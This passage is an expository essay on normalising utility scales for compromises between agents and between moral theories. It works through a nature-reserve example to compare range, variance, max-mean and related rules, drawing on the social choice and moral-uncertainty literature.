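Hausman meant this mainly as a criticism of the idea that people's welfare consists in getting what they prefer, because the rule often conflicts with our judgements about who is better off. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, Sevilla (2009) gives an example of two people who both have their best option and so are equally well off under the rule, although one is depressed and the other is happy. In a 1996 note on *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, Ruth Weintraub argued that Hausman had not shown that range normalisation is the only possible comparison.

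Sevilla's example is not much of a problem for Ana and Ben, whose compromise isn't about their moods. But Hausman's argument doesn't help them either. Ana can accept that she and Ben would be equally dissatisfied at the bottom of their rankings and still ask why this should determine how much wilderness to give up for the sake of animals. Hausman's comparison also uses an agent's ranking of everything it has ever thought of. He explicitly distinguished this from using the best and worst feasible options, so his argument doesn't support choosing plan P because of the developer's letter.

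### Which axiom brings the range in

Another kind of defence shows that only relative utilitarianism meets certain general conditions on a compromise. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, weakened the conditions of Arrow's theorem for this purpose. They cite the argument that a group can't tell from people's preferences between x and y alone whether one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x. It has to look at how both people compare x and y with other options.

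In plain words, their main conditions are:

- **Lottery axioms.** The agents and the group all rank lotteries consistently, as in Harsanyi's theorem.
- **Monotonicity.** The group's ranking responds in the right direction to its members' preferences, in a very weak sense.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in preferences don't make the group's ranking jump.
- **Anonymity.** If two agents swapped preferences, the group's ranking would stay the same.
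- **Redundant options.** Suppose everyone thinks an option is exactly as good as a certain lottery over the other options. Adding or removing it then makes no difference to how the group ranks the others.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that the continuity condition has to be complicated because a simple one would contradict the other requirements. They replace monotonicity and continuity with separability, which requires the rate of exchange between two agents to depend only on those two agents' preferences. Separability prevents a group from giving someone extra weight for having unusual views in order to protect minorities, while the condition on redundant options prevents the group from giving someone less weight because their preferences seem to be in bad taste.

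Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that when redundant options make no difference, the weights can depend only on the outline of the feasible outcomes on the graph, not on how many options lie inside it or where. If Ana's weight must also depend on her preferences alone, the only thing left to use is how far the outline extends along her axis, which is her range. This is a sketch, not a proof. Börgers and Choo found errors in the version of the theorem that Dhillon published in 1998, and they don't know whether anyone can repair it. Their own theorem leads to the same rule but needs at least three agents and more than six times as many options as agents.

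Dhillon thought that if any single axiom makes the agents comparable, it must be anonymity, because it rules out using different scales for different people. This is right, but anonymity also allows scales other than the range, and the condition on redundant options excludes those. Variance normalisation, for example, treats the agents symmetrically but breaks that condition. Suppose the owners add a plan that both consider as good as an even toss between Q and R. The new plan is neither best nor worst for anyone, so the ranges stay the same, but the variance of each owner's utilities changes.

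The condition is attractive for a plan like that, since the owners could already have tossed a coin. But it only gives them a reason to ignore the options in the middle, not to let the extremes determine the exchange rate. The condition doesn't cover the sale, because no lottery over the other options is as bad for Ben. Börgers and Choo use their axioms to describe how a planner might in fact choose, and make no moral claims for them.

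### Karni and Weymark's measure of strength

Karni and Weymark give a shorter derivation. They keep Harsanyi's axioms, with the stronger unanimity condition, and assume that for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. They then add a single axiom of impartiality, which requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent.

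This is open to objection because of how Karni and Weymark define "equally strongly". They measure the strength of an agent's preference by the increase in the probability of the best outcome, rather than the worst, that the agent would value equally. On the list without the sale and the farm, Ana prefers Q to R with a strength of 4/11, or 0.36, and Ben prefers R to Q with a strength of 3/11, or 0.27. If the farm lease joins the list, the strength of Ana's preference drops to 4/50, or 0.08, and Ben's is then more than three times as strong as hers.

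So the definition of strength already includes the range before the axiom is applied. The proof would work equally well with a different definition. For example, measuring strength on a variance-normalised scale and adding the same impartiality axiom would lead to variance normalisation.

Karni and Weymark say that their definition is a normative judgement. They defend it as a natural measure that is simple to calculate with, and point out that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being. They also describe their arguments for it as contentious and do not claim to have made a compelling case for using relative utilitarianism. Treating people as having equal capacities is a respectable moral position when a government divides medicine or housing. For Ana and Ben, it would mean claiming that the gap between the best and worst outcomes is equally important on both of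 their moral views, which neither of them believes.

### Would people who disagree morally accept the rule?

Agents might accept range normalisation as a way of sharing influence, without believing that it measures anything. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, gives two arguments that suit this reading. His version sets 0 at the no-deal outcome and 1 at the best outcome each agent could get without making anyone else worse off than they would be with no deal.

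One of Pivato's arguments concerns an arbitrator choosing between ways of settling disputes. The arbitrator thinks that always giving all the gains to Ana is as bad as always giving them all to Ben. This assumption, together with some conditions on unanimity and lotteries, leads to Pivato's version of the rule. In the reserve case, the most Ana can gain while leaving Ben as well off as with no deal is 9.67, and the equivalent maximum for Ben is 9.6. If those two gains count equally, r is almost exactly 1 and plan Q wins. The sale and the farm lease have no effect, because both are worse than no deal.

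Pivato doubts that the parties themselves would be so even-handed. He observes that even great champions of democracy tend to think their own dictatorship would be "not quite as evil" as someone else's. He therefore recommends the condition only for a neutral arbitrator. Moral disagreement is a greater obstacle than this vanity. Ana thinks a reserve run entirely for the animals would be good and one run entirely for wilderness would be cruel. She can accept the condition as a fair procedure but can't derive it from her values.

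His other argument is about people who must choose a rule before they know which bargains they will face. They expect to be in each role equally often, for instance as employer and as employee, and they expect the size of the stakes to be unrelated to a bargain's other features. Among scale-invariant rules, relative utilitarianism then gives each of them the highest utility on average. This is a good reason for traders who sometimes buy and sometimes sell to adopt the rule. Ana, however, has the same values in every negotiation and will never be in Ben's position. If Ben's view makes him dread development everywhere, he can predict that a rule based on worst outcomes will repeatedly reduce his influence.

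Oesterheld makes a similar point about agents who can't communicate and have to guess what the others will do. An agent who accepts range normalisation because it benefits from the rule learns little about whether agents who lose by it will accept it too. He thinks the rule may be a biased compromise even though its formula looks neutral.

### Can an unwanted option still be relevant?

Options nobody wants should sometimes influence a choice, so the obvious complaint about the developer's letter, that they should have no influence, goes too far. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) defends relative utilitarianism with an example by Pearce that shows this. Five kindergarten children would be affected by a choice between x and y. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each, and under y they get 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness and will survive only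 under y. If only preferences between x and y count, x wins by four to one.

We can add, for each of the first four children, an outcome in which that child dies. Nobody can or would choose these outcomes, but with them on the list, an extra toy is a tiny fraction of each of these children's ranges, and y wins easily. Without them, one toy is the entire range for all four, so range normalisation recommends x. A short list of outcomes can therefore be worse than a long one, because it inflates small preferences.

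The example works because the added outcomes are the same for every child. Hardly anyone doubts that dying is about as bad for one child as for another, so the bottom of the scale means the same thing for all of them. The sale and the farm lease don't give Ana's and Ben's scales a common bottom in this way. To justify the scale, someone would have to argue that selling the land is as bad on Ben's view as leasing the barns is on Ana's, which no third party can establish from their preferences.

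### Misreporting

Scale invariance stops Ben from gaining by doubling his numbers, but Pivato calls it only a weak protection against manipulation. Ben can still lie about his preferences. Suppose both the sale and the lease are on the list, so r is 1 and Q wins. If Ben says his utility for the sale is −20 instead of −40, his range falls to 30, r rises to 1.67 and he gets plan R, which he prefers. If he says −8, he gets S. He risks nothing by lying, since the owners aren't going to sell, and Ana would find the lie hard to disprove.

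He could also lie about the plans themselves. On the list without the sale and the lease, he only has to claim that Q is worth 3 to him instead of 5. Q then scores 11, less than R's 12. But Ana can lie too. If he reports −1 for Q and she reports −1 for R, Q and R each drop to 7, while P and S each score 9. The owners would then end up with one of the two extreme plans. Even a fair toss between those plans would be worse for both owners than Q, which they could have had by telling the truth.

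Agents can gain by lying under many other rules too, so this objection is not decisive. Lying also matters less when agents have to infer each other's values from evidence instead of asking, as in Oesterheld's paper. Range normalisation is unusually exposed to lying because so much depends on the worst outcome, which is often the one that people have thought about least and will never have to choose.

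### An agent with a rare peak

Oesterheld describes a problem that arises even if everyone is honest and has equal power. One agent cares most about a state of the world that is hardly ever within reach, and its other preferences are slight in comparison. The other agent only distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, and most decisions make some difference to the chance of an outcome it considers good.

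For example, suppose two trustees award one grant a year, and whoever has more at stake on the normalised scale decides where it goes. One of them wants to cure a certain disease. She values a cure at 1, and ordinary grants differ by at most 0.02 for her. The other values a good result at 1 and a bad result at 0, and the choice of grant changes the probability of a good result by 30 percentage points, so he has 0.3 at stake each year. He therefore decides in ordinary years, and she decides only when a cure is within reach and she has 1 at stake. If that happens once in a hundred years, he decides 99 of the grants and she decides one.

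A defender can reply that she gets her way when it matters most to her, and that she would give up as many as 50 ordinary grants for a cure. But if her utilities add up over the years, the 99 grants she loses are worth 1.98 to her, almost twice as much as the cure. A chance of a cure may also never come up, in which case she gets nothing. If a cure came within reach every ten years, she would win 10 units and lose at most 1.8, and the rule would suit her well. The objection is therefore strong when the peak is very rare and weakens as the peak becomes more common. Oesterheld concludes that an agent in her position may have no reason to accept the compromise.

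The trustees could instead normalise over each year's options separately, so that the gap between that year's best and worst grants always counts as 1 for both of them. This would give her more influence in ordinary years, but she would lose her advantage in the year of the cure, because his preference would then count as much as hers.

### Fixing the list of outcomes in advance

Peitler and Schlag study both ways of choosing which outcomes to include. In one of their rules, the scale runs from the worst to the best option that is currently feasible, so the group's ranking of two plans can change when a third option appears or disappears. In the other, the scale covers all possible outcomes, feasible or not, so preferences about unavailable outcomes affect the result. Each rule follows from a set of axioms that also works for two agents if there are at least eight possible outcomes, one more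 than in the reserve case.

A fixed list solves the problem of the developer's letter. If the sale and the lease are both on it from the start, r is 1 and plan Q wins, whether or not anybody makes an offer. The owners no longer gain by soliciting offers, and trustees can use the same weights for every grant. But if the owners had fixed a list with the sale and not the lease, they would be just as committed to plan P. Peitler and Schlag warn, about an earlier theory, that a planner who may pick the relevant outcomes by hand could justify nearly any decision. Their own rule uses every possible outcome, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are possible. When they apply it to a monopolist's prices, they count every outcome that could result from a price at or above cost. That is sensible for a market, but a nature reserve has no similar natural limit on which outcomes to count.

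Suppose the list is made as long as possible, so that it covers the whole world. Ana cares about animals everywhere, and her range is a million of her units. Ben cares only about this reserve, so his is still 50. Then r is 20,000, plan S wins, and Ana has practically no say over land she half owns, because her concern extends further than Ben's. The reserve is the only thing they have to decide together, since Ben has no interest in what happens elsewhere. This weakens the defence that the reserve really is a small matter on Ana's view and that she should get her way on larger ones, because she doesn't need Ben's agreement on those.

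Hausman went further and set the range using everything a person has ever conceived of. He admitted that people who are good at imagining misery then count as better off, because their actual situation is further above the worst they have imagined. In a compromise, they would also have less influence. Each time Ben thinks of a new worst outcome, his range widens and his preference between Q and R counts for less.

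Some agents have no worst outcome. If Ana thinks that every additional suffering animal makes the world worse by the same amount, without limit, her utility has no lower bound and so she has no range. Hausman accepted that comparison is impossible in such cases. Oesterheld notes a milder case, in which utility approaches a limit without ever reaching it, and the limit can serve as the end of the scale. For Ana, the owners could agree on a cap, such as the largest number of animals that could ever live on Earth. But doubling the cap would roughly double her range and halve her weight, so the owners would still be arguing about the weights when they argued about how many animals the Earth can hold.

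## Variance normalisation and the idea of equal say

Range normalisation depends only on each agent's best and worst outcomes, so a single letter from a developer could change the plan. Some philosophers have looked for a scale that depends on all the options. They were mostly working on a related problem, in which the conflicting values belong to one person who can't decide which moral theory is right.

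### One person, several moral theories

A single owner choosing a plan for the reserve might find Ana's moral view and Ben's equally convincing. Her credence in each view, or degree of belief that it is correct, would then be one half. The two columns of the table would now represent choice-worthiness, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) define in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* as the net strength of a person's reasons for choosing an option. A popular recommendation is to multiply an option's choice-worthiness on each view by the credence in that view, add the results, and pick the option with the highest total.

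This owner has the same problem as Ana and Ben, because her credences don't tell her whether r is 1 or 2. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) illustrate this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Prioritarianism could be utilitarianism with extra concern for the badly off, or utilitarianism with less concern for the well off. Both descriptions fit the prioritarian's beliefs about which acts are better, but they give prioritarianism different weights relative to utilitarianism.

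In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), Ted Lockhart proposed a solution called the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any situation, the highest degree of rightness that any available option has under a theory should be the same for every theory, and so should the lowest. This is range normalisation, applied separately to each choice.

In 1970, Amartya Sen had already objected to the same rule as a way of comparing people's utilities. He argued that one could just as well give each person's worst option 0 and make the utilities of all the options add up to 1, and that this would look equally fair. If everyone has the same number of options, Sen's alternative equalises the gap between the worst option's utility and the average. Andrew Sepielli later asked why Lockhart equalised the best and worst options and not, say, the best and the average. Both critics thought that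 nothing favoured one scale over another, and neither was recommending a new one.

### Six scales and one reserve

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree, and compare the three scales above with three of their own. Ana's utilities for the four plans and no deal are 10, 8, 4, 0 and −1, with an average of 4.2. Each rule takes a different figure from such a list:

- **Range:** the best minus the worst, which is 11 for Ana.
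- **Max-mean:** the best minus the average, 5.8.
- **Mean-min:** the average minus the worst, 5.2.
- **Variance:** the average squared distance from the average, 18.56. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 4.31.
- **Median deviation:** the average distance from the middle option, 3.8.
- **Mean difference:** the average gap between two options, 6.

Each rule makes its figure the same for everyone, so r is again Ana's figure divided by Ben's. For variance normalisation, the figure to use is the standard deviation, because doubling an agent's utilities doubles their standard deviation but quadruples their variance.

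The table gives r and the winning plan when every option on the list has equal weight.

| Rule | Four plans and no deal | The same, plus the sale (X) | The same, plus the farm lease (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00, Q | 0.22, P | 4.55, S |
| Variance | 1.00, Q | 0.26, P | 3.83, S |
| Mean difference | 1.00, Q | 0.30, P | 3.23, S |
| Median deviation | 1.00, Q | 0.38, Q | 2.52, S |
| Max-mean | 1.04, Q | 0.51, Q | 2.03, R |
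| Mean-min | 0.96, Q | 0.12, P | 8.19, S |

All six rules choose Q on the short list, but their agreement isn't evidence that Q is right or that the rules are very similar. Ana's and Ben's columns contain almost the same five numbers, attached to different plans. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these scales with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that all the methods agree when the situation is exactly symmetrical. Adding both X and Y keeps the near-symmetry, and all six rules again choose Q.

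Adding only one of them destroys it. Variance then does hardly better than range. It takes every option into account, but it squares the distances, so one extreme option counts for more than all the others together. Max-mean is steadier because the sale lowers Ben's worst utility by 39 units but his average by only 7.4, so he keeps enough weight to get Q. But even under max-mean, the choice between Q and R depends on which unwanted offer the owners received.

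### What "equal say" is supposed to mean

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think we can judge these scales by a principle of equal say: theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what the person does. They want a method that doesn't favour any theory because of its content. Suppose someone is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism, and gives the remaining credence to a view on which a lie is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both views put the same value on saving a life, the second view decides almost every question about lying despite its tiny credence, and the person may not lie even to save billions of people.

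One could object that we owe fairness to people, not to theories. If most decisions matter little according to a theory, perhaps we should accept that and not scale up its values to give it equal say. The three authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They think it matters more if the aim is only to reach a reasonable decision, whether or not the theories have a true exchange rate. The objection has less force for Ana and Ben, since they are people and can be treated unfairly.

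Max-mean and mean-min normalisation give unequal weight to theories that are mirror images of each other. Suppose one theory rates nine options at 0 and one at −10, and another rates nine at 0 and one at +10. The distance from best to average is 1 for the first theory and 9 for the second, so max-mean gives the first nine times as much weight. Mean-min has the opposite bias. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see no reason to treat the two theories differently and reject both rules.

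Bargaining may give a reason to treat very good and very bad options differently. Agents will all avoid an option they all dislike, whereas a very good option is what an agent hopes to get from the deal. This asymmetry looks like a defect here, but it also softens the effect of the developer's letter on Ben.

Their case against range normalisation uses the example of Sophie, who has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist view that sorts acts into permissible and forbidden, and forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she must tell the truth. This would hold even if her credence in the absolutist view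 were 0.000001 per cent.

Variance normalisation reduces the weight of a theory that places many options at the two ends of its scale. Suppose there are a hundred options. The absolutist view rates half of them 0 and half 1, while the utilitarian view rates one 0, one 1 and the other 98 at 0.5. Both views have a range of 1, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07. Relative to the absolutist view, the utilitarian view therefore gets about seven times as much weight under variance normalisation as under range normalisation.

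### Distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define "equal say" in two ways. A theory that rates all options the same has no influence on the decision, so one definition measures a theory's say by how far its ratings are from the nearest set of uniform ratings.

With only two options, this can be drawn on a graph. A theory that rates them −4 and 1 is the point (−4, 1), and the uniform theories, which rate both options equally, form the diagonal. The nearest point on the diagonal is (−1.5, −1.5), about 3.54 away. A theory that rates the options 3 and 4 is only 0.71 from the diagonal, so giving the two theories equal say requires shrinking the first by a factor of five relative to the second. With more options, the nearest uniform theory still gives each option the average rating, and the distance to it is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories at equal distances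 have equal variance.

The result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. The same argument leads to median deviation if distance is the sum of the separate differences, as when walking along a grid of streets, and to range normalisation if distance is the largest single difference. There are infinitely many measures between these two. Straight-line distance is special because it treats all directions in the space alike, but the authors concede that it is not obviously the correct measure and that the argument alone does not establish variance normalisation. Neither owner is likely to have a view on which kind of distance in a space of ratings is fair.

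### The chance of tipping a decision

The other approach uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one extra vote changes the result when we know nothing about how the others will vote. Here the extra vote is a very small increase in the credence in one theory.

Suppose a theory rates one option d units above another, and we give that theory slightly more credence. This shifts the comparison between the two options by an amount proportional to d. The shift changes the choice only if the options were almost tied, and the chance of a tie that close is also proportional to d. Averaged over all pairs of options, this chance is proportional to the average gap between the theory's ratings, so giving theories equal voting power leads to the mean-difference rule.

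A theory also has more to gain from some changes than from others. Utilitarians care much less about getting their way over a pinprick than over a million deaths. If changing the choice is worth d to the theory and the chance of doing so is proportional to d, the expected benefit is proportional to d². The average squared gap between options is proportional to the variance, so this argument also leads to variance normalisation. Because d depends on the scale, the authors require that the same scale be used to measure the benefit and to make the decision. They prove that only variance normalisation meets this requirement while giving every theory the same expected benefit.

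The proof assumes nearly complete ignorance about the other theories. Before anyone looks at them, every option must be equally likely to be in contention, and knowing that one option is available must not help us predict which others are. This assumption might suit a person who expects to face thousands of unknown decisions, but it doesn't fit Ana and Ben, who know each other's preferences.

With the sale on their list, pairs that include it account for about 96 per cent of the sum of Ben's squared gaps. Under the argument, his power to prevent the sale therefore counts as nearly all of his influence, and normalisation scales down the rest of his preferences to compensate. But Ana doesn't want to sell either, so Ben never needs that power, yet having it reduces his weight in the choice between P and Q.

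Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance because it is the only scale that both approaches support, and because they find the assumptions behind it the most natural in each case. *Moral Uncertainty* makes the stronger claim that only variance gives theories equal say under either way of making that idea precise. The tentative version is easier to defend, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' article also shows that range, median deviation and mean difference each follow from a variant of one of the approaches. The results still partly answer the charge of arbitrariness, since neither approach supports max-mean or mean-min.

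### Normalising each choice or all choices together

All the figures in the table come from the options the owners are currently considering. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, following Sen, call this narrow normalisation. Broad normalisation sets the scale once, using every situation in which a person might have to choose, weighted by its probability.

Narrow normalisation can make someone go round in circles. Suppose a woman has to decide who should receive a legacy, and has credence in three moral theories:

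| Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Forest | School | Clinic |
| 0.3 | Clinic | Forest | School |
| 0.3 | School | Clinic | Forest |

When only two recipients are available, every narrow rule sets the gap between them to the same size on all three theories. She therefore compares the total credence in the theories favouring each one. The school beats the clinic by 0.7 to 0.3, the forest beats the school by 0.7 to 0.3, and the clinic beats the forest by 0.6 to 0.4. If she has promised the money to the clinic and can change the recipient for a small fee, she could pay to switch to the school, then to the forest, then back to the clinic.

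A broad rule avoids this because the weights stay the same in all three comparisons. If each theory rates its options 2, 1 and 0, and the theories are weighted only by credence, the forest scores 1.1, the school 1.0 and the clinic 0.9, so the forest beats both alternatives.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't think the cycles are necessarily decisive. They think it matters more that the stakes of a decision can differ between theories. Whether to tell a small lie may matter a great deal to a follower of Kant and hardly at all to a utilitarian, but a narrow rule gives both theories the same stakes in every choice. Similarly, if Q and R were the only options, any narrow rule would give Ana's preference for Q and Ben's preference for R equal weight, and the result would be a tie however strongly either felt about the other plans.

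The broad version is much harder to apply, because one has to know where an option stands among all the options one might ever face. This difficulty is acceptable for the paper's purpose, which is to find a standard of what is right under moral uncertainty. Such a standard need not be a method that people can use. Ana and Ben, however, need to calculate the weights, and each has to be able to check the other's calculation.

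The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that variance normalisation, unlike range normalisation, can handle at least some theories that have no upper or lower limit. A theory's values can be unbounded and still have a finite variance if extreme values are rare enough.

### How many options are there?

"Rare enough" only means something if the options have probabilities. With seven options, we can give each a weight of one seventh, but there is no obvious way to weight infinitely many options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a drawback of variance normalisation, since it isn't clear that any weighting would be principled.

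Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the person's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities she would assign before she had any evidence. Her present beliefs would be a poor basis because the weights would change whenever she learned something or made a choice. She might then have to choose an option knowing that, once she had chosen it, she would wish she had chosen another.

The result in the reserve case depends heavily on the probability given to the sale. Suppose the other five options share the remaining probability equally. Under variance normalisation, plan Q wins if the sale's probability is below about 8.6 per cent, and plan P wins if it is above. The value of r is 0.70 when the sale's probability is 1 per cent, and 0.26 when it is one sixth, as in the table. A defender of variance normalisation can therefore say that the bad result in the table comes from treating the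 sale as no less likely than the owners' own plans. Ana and Ben would still have to agree on the sale's probability, and Ana gains if it is high.

Two people can also have different priors. The authors answer that combining people's preferences requires shared probabilities anyway, because a group whose members disagree about probabilities can't always respect unanimity and remain consistent. This is true of the probabilities of what will happen under each plan, many of which Ana and Ben could settle by asking an ecologist. It's harder to see who could tell them how likely a developer's offer was before anyone had any evidence.

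Equal weights avoid the question but make the result depend on how people count the options. If four developers make the same offer and the owners list each offer separately, r under max-mean falls from 0.51 to 0.32 and the plan changes from Q to P. Ben can use the same trick under variance normalisation. With one sale on the list, he gets plan P. If he lists the four plans and no deal in three versions each, differing only in the colour of the wardens' jackets, the weight of the sale falls to one sixteenth and he gets Q.

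If options are weighted by probability instead of equally, four identical offers could share the probability of one sale, and three versions of a plan could share the probability of that plan. This solves the problem as long as the parties agree on what counts as a version of the same thing. Range normalisation needs no such agreement because it ignores redundant options.

### Armstrong's tests

Armstrong treats indifference to duplicates as one of several axioms in *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*. He assumes that each utility function gets its scale without reference to the others, that small changes in credence don't make the combined values jump, and that the names of the options don't matter. All the scales in the table meet these conditions. His further axioms separate them:

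- **Reflection:** turning an agent's preferences upside down leaves the size of its unit unchanged.
- **Clones:** removing an option that is identical to another for every agent changes nothing.
- **Irrelevant observations:** it makes no difference whether the agents can first observe something that none of them cares about, such as whether the light of a distant star is slightly redder than expected.

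Range normalisation satisfies all of these conditions. Max-mean normalisation violates the reflection and clone conditions. Variance normalisation violates the clone condition and, in many cases, the condition on irrelevant observations.

That last failure is surprising, so an example may help. Suppose two trustees must decide in advance what their foundation will do in dry years and in wet years, which are equally likely. One cares only about the decision for dry years and the other only about the decision for wet years, and in each case the right decision is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Each trustee's expected utility is then either 0 or 5, with a standard deviation of 2.5 across the possible combinations of decisions. Suppose the foundation then makes separate decisions for wet years when a certain star looks reddish and wet years when it looks bluish, which are equally likely. The second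 trustee's expected utility across the possible combinations is now 0, 2.5, 2.5 or 5. The standard deviation drops to about 1.77, so variance normalisation raises this trustee's weight by 41 per cent, even though neither trustee cares about the star's colour.

Armstrong considers this a big worry, since nobody can set aside irrelevant details and work with the rest. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* he writes that the joint project failed in a sense, because no scale was better than the others in every way. Range normalisation, which he calls the dumbest of them, did best on the formal tests.

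Armstrong nevertheless preferred max-mean. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, he explains the scales in terms of how much utility an agent would give up to change who makes the decisions. On the range scale, the agent takes over from a nemesis who always picks the worst option for it. On the max-mean scale, it takes over from someone who chooses at random. Variance has no such interpretation. Armstrong finds the max-mean comparison more sensible, because the job of an agent with a single goal is to turn a random result into the best one. He doesn't see why the worst case should matter, and suspects that a scale based on it invites extortion.

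### Starting from a random dictator

Choosing an option at random still includes options that no agent would ever choose. A reader of *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested picking a theory at random and using its preferred policy instead, and Armstrong later proposed a scale based on this idea. The scale uses a hypothetical draw that picks one agent, whose favourite option the group would carry out. Each agent's unit is the difference between its utility for its own favourite and its expected utility under the draw. The draw only sets the scale, and the agents still maximise the sum of their scaled utilities.

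For Ana and Ben, the draw is an even toss between P and S, which gives each of them 4.5 on average. The distance to the favourite is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 for both, so r is 1 and plan Q wins. The sale and the lease have no effect because they are nobody's favourite. Duplicates make no difference either, and the owners don't need a probability for every option.

A bad option still affects the result if it is somebody's favourite. Suppose Ana thinks of a plan that is worth 11 to her, slightly more than P, but −40 to Ben. Under the draw she now expects 5 and he expects −15. Her distance to her favourite is 6 and his is 25, so r falls to 0.24 and plan P wins. The new plan scores only 1.4, nowhere near enough to win, but it lowers r by making the draw terrible for Ben. Ana would therefore gain by pretending that a plan like this was her favourite even if she slightly preferred P.

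Armstrong himself points out that his scale also counts a group's size twice. Suppose a third owner joins with exactly the same values as Ana. Range normalisation would give all three owners equal weight, so Ben would have half the combined weight of the other two, and plan Q would win. Under Armstrong's proposal, the draw now picks P two times out of three. The expected result is then closer to Ana's favourite and further from Ben's, so Ana and the new owner each get twice Ben's weight. Ben therefore has a quarter of their combined weight, and plan P wins.

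### Do the parties want equal influence?

A person who is unsure about morality has reasons to want a neutral scale that don't apply to agents in a bargain. The views she is trying to reconcile are all her own, and she doesn't risk losing any of them as a bargainer risks losing a partner. She also knows what each theory implies, so, as *Moral Uncertainty* points out, she doesn't need to worry about false reports.

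Ben can lie about the sale under variance normalisation just as he could under range normalisation. If the sale is the only option added to the list, claiming −20 instead of −40 gets him Q rather than P. Armstrong reports that variance normalisation offers some protection against lies when an agent doesn't know what the others want. Someone setting a rule for the distant future is again in that position, but the two neighbours are not, because they have discussed the reserve for years.

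Equal influence appeals most to parties who expect to make many decisions together and can't foresee them. Before seeing any applications, the trustees of a new foundation might reasonably ask for a rule that gives each of them the same expected influence. The voting argument for variance normalisation fits their situation fairly well, although they would still have to agree on how likely different kinds of grants are.

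The parties may not want equal influence. A founder who contributes two thirds of the money may expect two thirds of the say, and normalising the utility functions doesn't settle whether she deserves it. Under moral uncertainty, credences determine how much influence each theory gets. Patrick Kaczmarek defends a different idea of fair influence, splitting the resources themselves in proportion to credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, treat a person's moral theories as parties to a negotiation, but leave open whether this works better than adding up choice-worthiness on a common scale.

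A party to a real negotiation will also ask whether the deal benefits it. When variance normalisation selects plan P because of the developer's letter, Ben ends up worse off than if he had refused to take part, as in Treutlein's counterexample. He has no reason to accept this, even if he arguably had an equal say in the decision.

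## Why a compromise must beat no deal, and what counts as no deal

Agents can walk out of a negotiation, and have reason to if they would do better with no deal. Bargaining theorists therefore usually require a compromise to leave every agent at least as well off as no deal would, a condition they call individual rationality. Choosing the option with the highest sum of normalised utilities can violate this condition, because the sum treats no deal like any other option.

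Oesterheld gives the example of a millionaire and a beggar with different preferences. If a compromise gives both sets of preferences equal weight, the millionaire devotes half of her resources to what the beggar wants and gets very little in return. Suppose she has 1,000,000 euros and he has 100. They support different charities, and each person's utility is the square root of the amount their charity receives. Both utilities range from 0 to about 1,000, so range normalisation gives them equal weight. Their sum is highest when each charity gets half the money. Her utility then falls from 1,000 to 707, while his rises from 10 to 707.

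A smaller deal might still suit both of them. If the beggar could do something for her charity that money can't easily buy, such as winning over people who distrust the rich, she could donate to his charity in return.

### A counterexample that needs a repair

Treutlein makes the same objection to variance normalisation, using two players who each choose between two actions, here called A and B.

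| Player 1 chooses | Player 2 chooses | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | −3 | −1 |
| B | A | −1 | 3 |
| B | B | −4 | 2 |

Each player does better by choosing A, whatever the other does, so without a deal both choose A and get 0. The two columns have the same variance, so variance normalisation gives the players equal weight. The totals for the four rows are 0, −4, 2 and −2. The third row has the highest total, so it is chosen, and player 1 gets −1, which is worse than no deal. Range normalisation selects the same row, since both ranges are 4.

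But player 1 can never get more than 0, which they already get without a deal. No agreement, not even a lottery, could benefit them. Elsewhere in the paper, Treutlein assumes that all players can gain, reasoning that players who can't gain have no reason to take part. His example violates that assumption. It shows that variance normalisation can recommend a deal when the players have nothing to trade, and a mediator could avoid this mistake by checking for possible gains first. The example doesn't show that the rule would ever choose a harmful deal over a good one.

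The reserve case with the developer's offer does show this. Once the sale is an option, range and variance normalisation both choose plan P, which leaves Ben 1 unit worse off than no deal, although plan Q would have benefited both owners.

The obvious fix is to maximise the normalised sum only over outcomes that leave nobody worse off than no deal. With Ben's weight at 0.22 of Ana's, the best remaining outcome is the lottery between P and Q that gives Ana 9.67 and Ben 0. Ben is then indifferent between signing and refusing, and Ana gets all the gain from the agreement. This constraint, called individual rationality, only sets a minimum for each owner, so the scale still determines how they share any gain above it.

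Oesterheld therefore considers the stronger requirement that everyone gain equally. In the units of the reserve table, a lottery with a 4/7 chance of Q and a 3/7 chance of R gives both owners about 6.3. This rule also depends on the scale. If Ben doubles his column, the equal-gains outcome becomes a lottery with a 6/7 chance of Q and a 1/7 chance of P, which is worth 8.3 to Ana and only 4.1 to Ben in his original units. Both still gain under either scale. Oesterheld argues that a wrong comparison between the agents does less harm here than in an unweighted sum, because it changes how they divide the gains without making anyone lose.

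### Cake that no weighting divides well

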